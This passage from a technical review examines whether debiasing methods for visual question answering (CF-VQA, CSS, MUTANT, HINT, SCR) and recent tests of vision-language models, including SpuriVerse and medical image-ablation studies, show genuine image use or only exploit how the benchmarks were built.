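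Their own method, CF-VQA, leaves the training data unchanged. It trains three branches together, which receive the question alone, the image alone, and both. Unlike RUBi and LMH, it keeps the question-only branch when answering and subtracts its effect:

final score = h(z_q, z_v, z_k) − h(z_q, c, c)

For a given answer, z_q, z_v and z_k are the scores from the question, the image and both together, and h is the formula that combines them. The constant c replaces the score of a branch that receives no input. It is the same for every answer, which is equivalent to guessing at random. The first term is the full effect of the question and image. The second is the score the answer would have received if the model had been given the question but not the image. This second term is a counterfactual in the causal sense, and computing it doesn't require a changed image or question.

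The method also works with RUBi's formula, which has no image-only branch and multiplies z_k by σ(z_q), where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose a photograph shows green bananas, the question is "What colour are the bananas?" and c is 1:

| Answer | z_q | z_k | Full effect, z_k · σ(z_q) | Question alone, c · σ(z_q) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 3 | 2.0 | 1.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
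| Green | 0 | 3.0 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Large | −3 | 3.2 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The full effect is highest for "yellow", the usual colour of bananas. RUBi discards the question-only branch and uses z_k alone, which gives "large", an answer that fits the picture but not the question. The difference is highest for "green". Niu and colleagues argue that a question contains both a harmful prior (bananas are yellow) and useful context (the answer is a colour), and that subtraction removes the prior but keeps the context.

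Changing RUBi in this way raised its accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 47.11% to 54.69%. CF-VQA with UpDn and a formula that adds the three scores reached 53.55%, compared with 47.29% for the same trained model without the subtraction. On VQA v2, CF-VQA scored 63.54%, as good as plain UpDn.

The result depends heavily on how c is set. Another base network scored 38.46% without CF-VQA and 55.05% with it when c was a single constant for all answers. Setting c to match the frequency of each answer in the training data gave 38.06%, and learning a separate constant for each answer gave 27.52%, both below the score without CF-VQA.

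AdaVQA, by Guo and colleagues, changes only the loss, so it also adds no samples. The new loss makes the model keep rare and common answers to each type of question further apart. AdaVQA improved three networks by about 15 points on average.

### Scores by type of question

The table shows accuracy in per cent for methods based on UpDn. The first four columns are for VQA-CP v2 and the last is for VQA v2:

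| Method | All | Yes/no | Number | Other | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 39.74 | 42.27 | 11.93 | 46.05 | 63.48 |
| LMH | 52.45 | 69.81 | 44.46 | 45.54 | 61.64 |
| CF-VQA | 53.55 | 91.15 | 13.03 | 44.97 | 63.54 |
| LMH with CSS | 58.95 | 84.37 | 49.42 | 48.21 | 59.91 |
| LMH with CSS and global contrastive loss | 61.66 | 90.20 | 54.42 | 48.69 | 62.37 |
| MUTANT | 61.72 | 88.90 | 49.68 | 50.78 | 62.56 |

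Published scores for LMH on VQA v2 differ. Niu and colleagues report 56.35% and conclude that LMH overcorrects for the prior, but Chen and colleagues measured 61.64%, which suggests a much smaller loss.

Nearly all of CF-VQA's improvement is on yes-or-no questions, and its accuracy on "other" questions, such as those about colours or objects, is lower than plain UpDn's. The methods that add samples do better on "other" questions, but MUTANT's gain of 4.7 points there is a tenth of its gain on yes-or-no questions. A model can improve on yes-or-no questions just by avoiding the usual answer, since only one alternative is left, but if it avoids answering "white" when asked the colour of a shirt, it still has many colours to choose from.

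## Do the gains in visual question answering come from better use of the image?

Counterfactual samples raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2, but much of the gain came from questions that a model can get right without using the image. CSS produced its largest gain, almost ten points in overall accuracy, when Chen and colleagues added samples with hidden objects to the product-of-experts model's training data. In this extreme case, accuracy on yes-or-no questions rose from 41.96% to 74.98%, while accuracy on "other" questions fell from 46.25% to 45.50%.

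The published scores imply that about 30% of the test questions are yes-or-no questions, 15% ask for a number and 55% are "other". Multiplying each change in accuracy by these shares gives the contribution of each type of question to the overall gain. The figures are percentage points, and they don't add up exactly because the shares are estimates:

| Comparison | Yes/no | Number | Other | Overall gain |
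|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of experts, with and without hidden objects | 9.8 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 9.8 |
| LMH, with and without CSS | 4.3 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| UpDn, with and without CSS and the local contrastive loss | 11.4 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 16.9 |
| MUTANT and plain UpDn | 13.8 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 22.0 |

More than half of the questions are "other", but they supply less than a quarter of the gain in every row.

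Models can easily improve their scores on yes-or-no questions in VQA-CP because the test set roughly reverses how often each answer occurs in training. Suppose 90% of the training answers to "Is there a" questions are "no" and 90% of the test answers are "yes". A model that always answers "yes" would score 90% on the test without using the image, while a model that uses the image and answers correctly three times out of four would score 75%.

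CSS can push a model towards such a habit. Training on a sample with a hidden object lowers the score of the answer that was right for the full picture, so if 90% of the training answers are "no", about 90% of these samples lower the score of "no". This isn't enough by itself, since adding these samples raised plain UpDn's accuracy on yes-or-no questions only from 41.93% to 43.12%. It may have had more effect in the product-of-experts model, whose question-only branch already works against the usual answer.

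### Guessing against the training data

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, measured how well a program can do on VQA-CP v2 by exploiting this reversal. Without receiving the image, their simplest baseline recognises the type of question from its first few words and draws a random answer in proportion to the answer frequencies for that type in the training data. An inverted version, also without the image, draws answers in proportion to the inverse of those frequencies. If the training data contain 900 "no" answers and 100 "yes" answers to a type of question, it answers "yes" 90% of the time.

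Two other baselines use UpDn. One trains it normally, then discards its highest-scoring answer to every test question and gives the next one. The other also pairs training questions with random images and lowers the probability of the original answer for these pairs. A number λ sets how much this extra loss counts. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the last column giving overall accuracy on 8,000 questions held out from the training data:

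| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other | All | Held-out training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 25.87 | 9.27 | 2.57 | 10.44 | 37.62 |
| Random guesses, inverted | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 | 31.81 | 24.35 |
| UpDn | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 | 38.82 | 64.73 |
| UpDn, top answer discarded | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 | 40.61 | 30.90 |
| UpDn with random images, λ = 5 | 75.06 | 24.30 | 45.99 | 51.15 | 59.28 |
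| UpDn with random images, λ = 12 | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 | 55.37 | 54.24 |

The inverted guesses beat every published method in the researchers' comparison on both yes-or-no and number questions. LMH with CSS, which the researchers did not include, scored 84.37% on yes-or-no questions and 49.42% on number questions, barely more than the inverted guesses.

Teney and colleagues also point out that a simple classifier can recognise a question's answer type more than 99% of the time. One could therefore answer yes-or-no and number questions with inverted guesses and the rest with an ordinary model. With plain UpDn for the rest, the combination would score about 56% overall. This is higher than LMH's 52.45% and less than three points below LMH with CSS, although the image would affect only the "other" answers.

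Most published methods don't invert the frequencies this openly, but many penalise a model for agreeing with a question-only branch, or use the question's opening words, which determined how VQA-CP was split. Teney and colleagues argue that such methods exploit knowledge of how the test was built and would fail, or need considerable changes, if the bias came from another source.

### Choosing settings on the test data

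VQA-CP has no official validation set, so many researchers used the test set to choose a method's settings and decide when to stop training. These choices strongly affect results on yes-or-no and number questions. A developer who keeps whichever version scores best may therefore unintentionally select one that reverses the usual answers.

CSS has this problem because Chen and colleagues chose its settings by accuracy on the VQA-CP v2 test set. They compared different numbers of hidden objects and words, and different mixtures of the two, and used the best settings in their other experiments. The trained baselines in the table have the same problem, because Teney and colleagues deliberately followed common practice and reported results from the point in training with the highest test accuracy.

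Researchers normally check for harm on ordinary questions by retraining the model on VQA v2 and testing it there, but this can understate the harm. Answers such as "yes" and "no" are about equally common in VQA v2, so a method that discourages the usual answer has little effect. With λ at 12, random images lowered UpDn's accuracy on the held-out questions by 10.5 points. After retraining on VQA v2, the drop was only 2.7 points.

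Chen and colleagues also checked CSS this way. They measured the small drop they reported for LMH on separate models trained on VQA v2, and it came from yes-or-no questions, where accuracy fell from 77.85% to 73.25%. It doesn't show how much accuracy the model trained on VQA-CP lost on questions distributed like its training data. They also present the smaller accuracy gap between VQA v2 and VQA-CP, 0.96 points instead of 9.19, as evidence of less language bias, but 1.7 points of that reduction came from lower accuracy on VQA v2.

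### Random regions work as well

Another group of methods is meant to make models rely on the right part of the image. HINT and SCR, both from 2019, use human annotations to identify the image regions that matter for a question. HINT trains a model so that its answer depends most on the regions people ranked highest. SCR penalises a model if an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one does. Both raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 by 8 to 10 points.

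Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with the wrong regions. They reversed the human importance scores, so that the least relevant regions counted most, or replaced the scores with random numbers. Plain UpDn scored 40.1% on VQA-CP v2. With the two methods, average accuracy over five runs was as follows, in per cent:

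| Regions treated as important | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| From human annotations | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed throughout training | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn in every pass through the data | 48.1 | 49.2 |

None of the differences within a column was statistically significant. The versions trained on human-marked regions and those trained on other regions were also both right or both wrong on about 90% of questions, so they probably improved for the same reason.

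Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% for plain UpDn to between 69.6% and 75.9% for the different versions of HINT and SCR. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra training makes a model forget some of the training data's language priors, which helps when the test set reverses them. To check this, they added a loss that pushes the scores of all answers towards zero, whether or not the model is right, and uses no information about image regions. Applying it to a fixed 1% of the training questions raised test accuracy to 48.9%.

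The versions of HINT and SCR trained on human-marked regions relied on a relevant region more often than the versions trained on other regions. But even with human-marked regions, a relevant region was the strongest influence on only 29.76% of HINT's correct answers and 19.78% of SCR's. This small improvement in the use of the image did not make the models more accurate.

This experiment did not test CSS, which doesn't use human annotations or reward attention to particular regions. But the result shows that a plausible explanation and a large gain on VQA-CP are not enough to establish that a model uses the image better. The corresponding control for CSS would be to hide randomly chosen objects, assign labels in the same way and compare the gains.

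### Evidence beyond yes-or-no questions

Teney and colleagues recommend judging methods by their scores on "other" questions, which are harder to raise by guessing. CSS raised these scores by 1.6 points for UpDn and 2.7 for LMH, and the local contrastive loss raised UpDn's by 3.7. MUTANT scored 4.7 points higher than plain UpDn. These gains are small, but inverted guessing can't explain them.

These gains still don't show that carefully chosen edits are necessary. Pairing questions with random images raised accuracy on "other" questions by 2.0 points when λ was 5, which is between the gains from CSS on the two models. Accuracy on "other" questions held out from the training set fell by 2.3 points. Teney and colleagues think this loss is small enough to suggest some real improvement in generalisation.

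In the contrastive version of CSS, random mismatches had worked almost as well overall as counterfactual negatives, and accuracy on "other" questions was 48.06% with either kind. However, Chen and colleagues varied only the negatives in the contrastive loss, and both models also trained on ordinary CSS samples, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether those samples need careful selection. Contrastive training as a whole raised LMH's accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 83.37% to 90.20%, while its accuracy on "other" questions fell from 48.97% to 48.69%.

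Testing the same trained model on common and rare answers avoids the problem with retraining. Gradient supervision, which trains on the difference between an original and its edit, is one of the few counterfactual methods with such results for VQA-CP. For "other" questions, it scored 45.9% on the test set, about 2 points more than Teney and colleagues' UpDn, and 53.6% on questions held out from the training set, about 2 points less than UpDn.

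GQA-OOD also tests the same model on both common and rare answers. Compared with plain UpDn, UpDn trained with the refined version of CSS gained 1.5 points on rare answers but lost 2.2 on common ones. When the global contrastive loss was added, the model beat plain UpDn by 1.3 points on rare answers and 0.5 on common ones. Chen and colleagues used a single random seed, so these small differences may not be reliable, but gains on both are what one would expect from a model that has improved without simply avoiding common answers.

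### Does the model use the right objects?

Chen and colleagues also tried to measure image use directly. They found the object with the strongest influence on each answer and scored how closely its name matched the nouns in the question and answer. In the 2020 paper, CSS raised LMH's average score from 29.67 to 33.43. In the 2021 paper, the original CSS lowered it from 17.81 to 16.54, and the refined version raised it to 18.81. CSS matches names in the same way to decide which objects it may hide, so even a consistent improvement would not be independent evidence of better image use.

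Human annotations provide a more independent test. On the annotated part of VQA-CP v2, Reich and Schultz found that UpDn answered 36.15% of questions correctly without relying on the relevant objects and 14.16% correctly while relying on them. So VQA-CP makes one shortcut less useful but doesn't force a model to use the right evidence. Later benchmarks, such as VQA-VS from 2022, cover several kinds of shortcut, but Reich and Schultz note that nobody had verified whether a model must use the relevant parts of the image to do well on them.

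They built a test, GQA-AUG, that comes closer to requiring this. It represents a picture with written descriptions of its objects, converted into numbers, instead of pixels. For a question whose answer is "cat", a program changes the relevant object's description to "dog", "bird" and so on, and leaves the question unchanged. A model that relies on which animal usually goes with the question will then give the wrong answer.

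UpDn scored 40.09% on the original questions and 16.27% on the altered ones. Only 3.70% of its answers to the altered questions were correct without relying on the relevant object. A rule-based system that looks up the requested information scored 81.23%, so the altered questions are answerable.

When Reich and Schultz corrected the training descriptions so that they always contained the information needed for the answer, UpDn's accuracy on altered questions rose sharply, to 64.36%, while its accuracy on the original ones barely changed. They did not change how often each answer occurred in training, so this improvement can't come from reversing a language prior. It suggests that unreliable visual input is one reason models learn to rely on the question. But the altered object's name is part of the input, which makes the task easier than recognising an animal in a photograph. They also tested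 no models trained with CSS or MUTANT, so it is unknown whether those methods would help here.

### Spurious correlations in vision-language models

Developers don't train today's vision-language models on VQA-CP, but these models still tend to give the usual answer when a picture contradicts it. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for errors caused by spurious features among 11,225 questions from four benchmarks that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o suggested that a spurious feature had caused 1,717 of these errors, and human annotators agreed in 194 cases. In one example, a model says it is raining when the picture shows a person holding an umbrella in sunshine.

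The researchers tested each suspected feature with counterfactual images. For the umbrella, they generated ten pictures with it and ten without it, all showing sunny weather. They kept a question if any of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate on the pictures with the feature. This left 124 questions, each about a different correlation. The check is better than accepting GPT-4o's explanation of its own mistake, but a 30-point difference is only three pictures out of ten, so some questions may have passed by chance.

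All 15 models scored below the 40.7% expected from random guessing on the 124 original questions. The best two scored 37.9%, and GPT-4o scored 15.32%. On ordinary questions from the same benchmarks, scores ranged from 64% to 85%. This contrast exaggerates how often spurious features mislead models, because the researchers selected questions that GPT-4o had got wrong. All the models were released in 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't describe current models.

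Yang and colleagues improved models' accuracy by warning them that the picture might contain spurious features and asking them to describe these before answering. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 16.13% to 41.94%, though it fell by about 2 points on ordinary questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, improved from 37.90% to 51.61%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning without the warning raised GPT-4o's accuracy only to 25.00% and left Qwen's unchanged.

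Yang and colleagues then tested whether training on some spurious correlations helps with others. They fine-tuned models on 70% of the correlations, used 10% for validation and tested on the remaining 20%. Training on the original photographs raised Qwen's accuracy on unseen correlations from 35.20% to 45.60%, while training on the generated pictures that contained the spurious feature raised it to 78.40%. They conclude that models can learn a general strategy of using the whole scene.

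A model might also improve on these questions simply by learning to reject whatever answer first seems likely, because that answer is usually wrong. This explanation, similar to the one for VQA-CP, could account for the improvement to 45.60%, but not for all of the improvement to 78.40%. A model that always rejected its original choice would miss the 35.20% of questions it used to get right, so it could score at most 64.80%. Some of what the model learned must therefore have been more selective.

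The result is also limited because the test contains only about 25 correlations. There were ten generated pictures for every original photograph, so the difference between 45.60% and 78.40% may partly reflect the amount of training data. As a control, Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned on an equally large set of ordinary questions, and they contrast this with the gains from training on spurious correlations. Training on spurious correlations made Qwen less vulnerable to misleading features, but they report that its performance on ordinary questions fell by 14%.

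### Removing the image from medical questions

In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested whether models need the image to answer questions about X-rays, tissue samples and other medical images. They replaced each image with a grey rectangle, shuffled its patches, left it out entirely, or swapped it for a hard negative, which is a very similar image with a different recorded answer.

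They used hard negatives to train a model called CORAL, which starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. During training, the model receives this reward:

reward = 1 if the answer is correct + 0.5 if the answer changes when the hard negative replaces the image

A model that gives the right answer to both versions of the input without using the image gets a reward of 1, and one that also changes its answer when the image changes gets 1.5. But the new answer doesn't have to be right for the hard negative. The search for hard negatives compares only the recorded answers, which may belong to different questions. Some pairs of images also have a similarity of 1.00. In such cases, the correct answer to the original question may not change, but the reward still encourages the model to change its answer.

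Zafar and colleagues compared CORAL with the original Qwen model and with two versions that other developers had trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. One had trained on medical text and the other on medical images with questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 400 questions from four datasets:

| Model | Real image | Blank image | Shuffled image | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
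| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.5 | 43.5 | 43.8 | 34.5 |
| Trained on text | 56.3 | 44.8 | 45.8 | 47.0 |
| Trained on images | 58.8 | 46.3 | 48.8 | 54.8 |
| CORAL | 63.3 | 51.0 | 46.8 | 50.8 |

The model trained on images lost only 4 points when the image was missing, so rewarding correct answers to questions about images doesn't ensure that a model uses the image. CORAL was the most accurate with real images, but its accuracy rose slightly more with blank images (7.5 points) than with real ones. Most of what it learned seems to have helped it answer without the image.

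Zafar and colleagues give more weight to what they call the visual hallucination rate, the share of questions that a model gets wrong with the real image but right with the shuffled one. This rate showed a statistically significant drop, from 14.0% to 6.0%. But a model that ignored images would give the same answer to both versions and have a rate of zero. CORAL gave the same answer to both on 69.8% of questions, compared with 51.8% for the original model, which the researchers acknowledge is unfavourable.

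The opposite cases, in which only the real image led to a correct answer, also became rarer, falling from 26.8% of questions for the original model (12.8 + 14.0) to 22.5% for CORAL (16.5 + 6.0). Each sum adds the difference in accuracy between real and shuffled images to the hallucination rate. CORAL therefore has a larger advantage with real images because they mislead it less often, not because they help with more questions.

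In a test of other models, replacing medical images with similar ones lowered accuracy by at most 6.5 points, compared with 48 to 61 points for everyday images. This suggests the models rely much less on medical images. However, a model that is only 13 points more accurate with the real image than with a blank one has much less accuracy to lose when the image is replaced.

The comparison also lacks a model trained on CORAL's data without the reward for changing its answer. The closest is the model trained on images, but its questions came from only one of the four datasets, while CORAL's training images came from three. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge this overlap between training and test benchmarks. CORAL's overall gain of 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 12.5) may therefore come partly or entirely from practice on similar questions.
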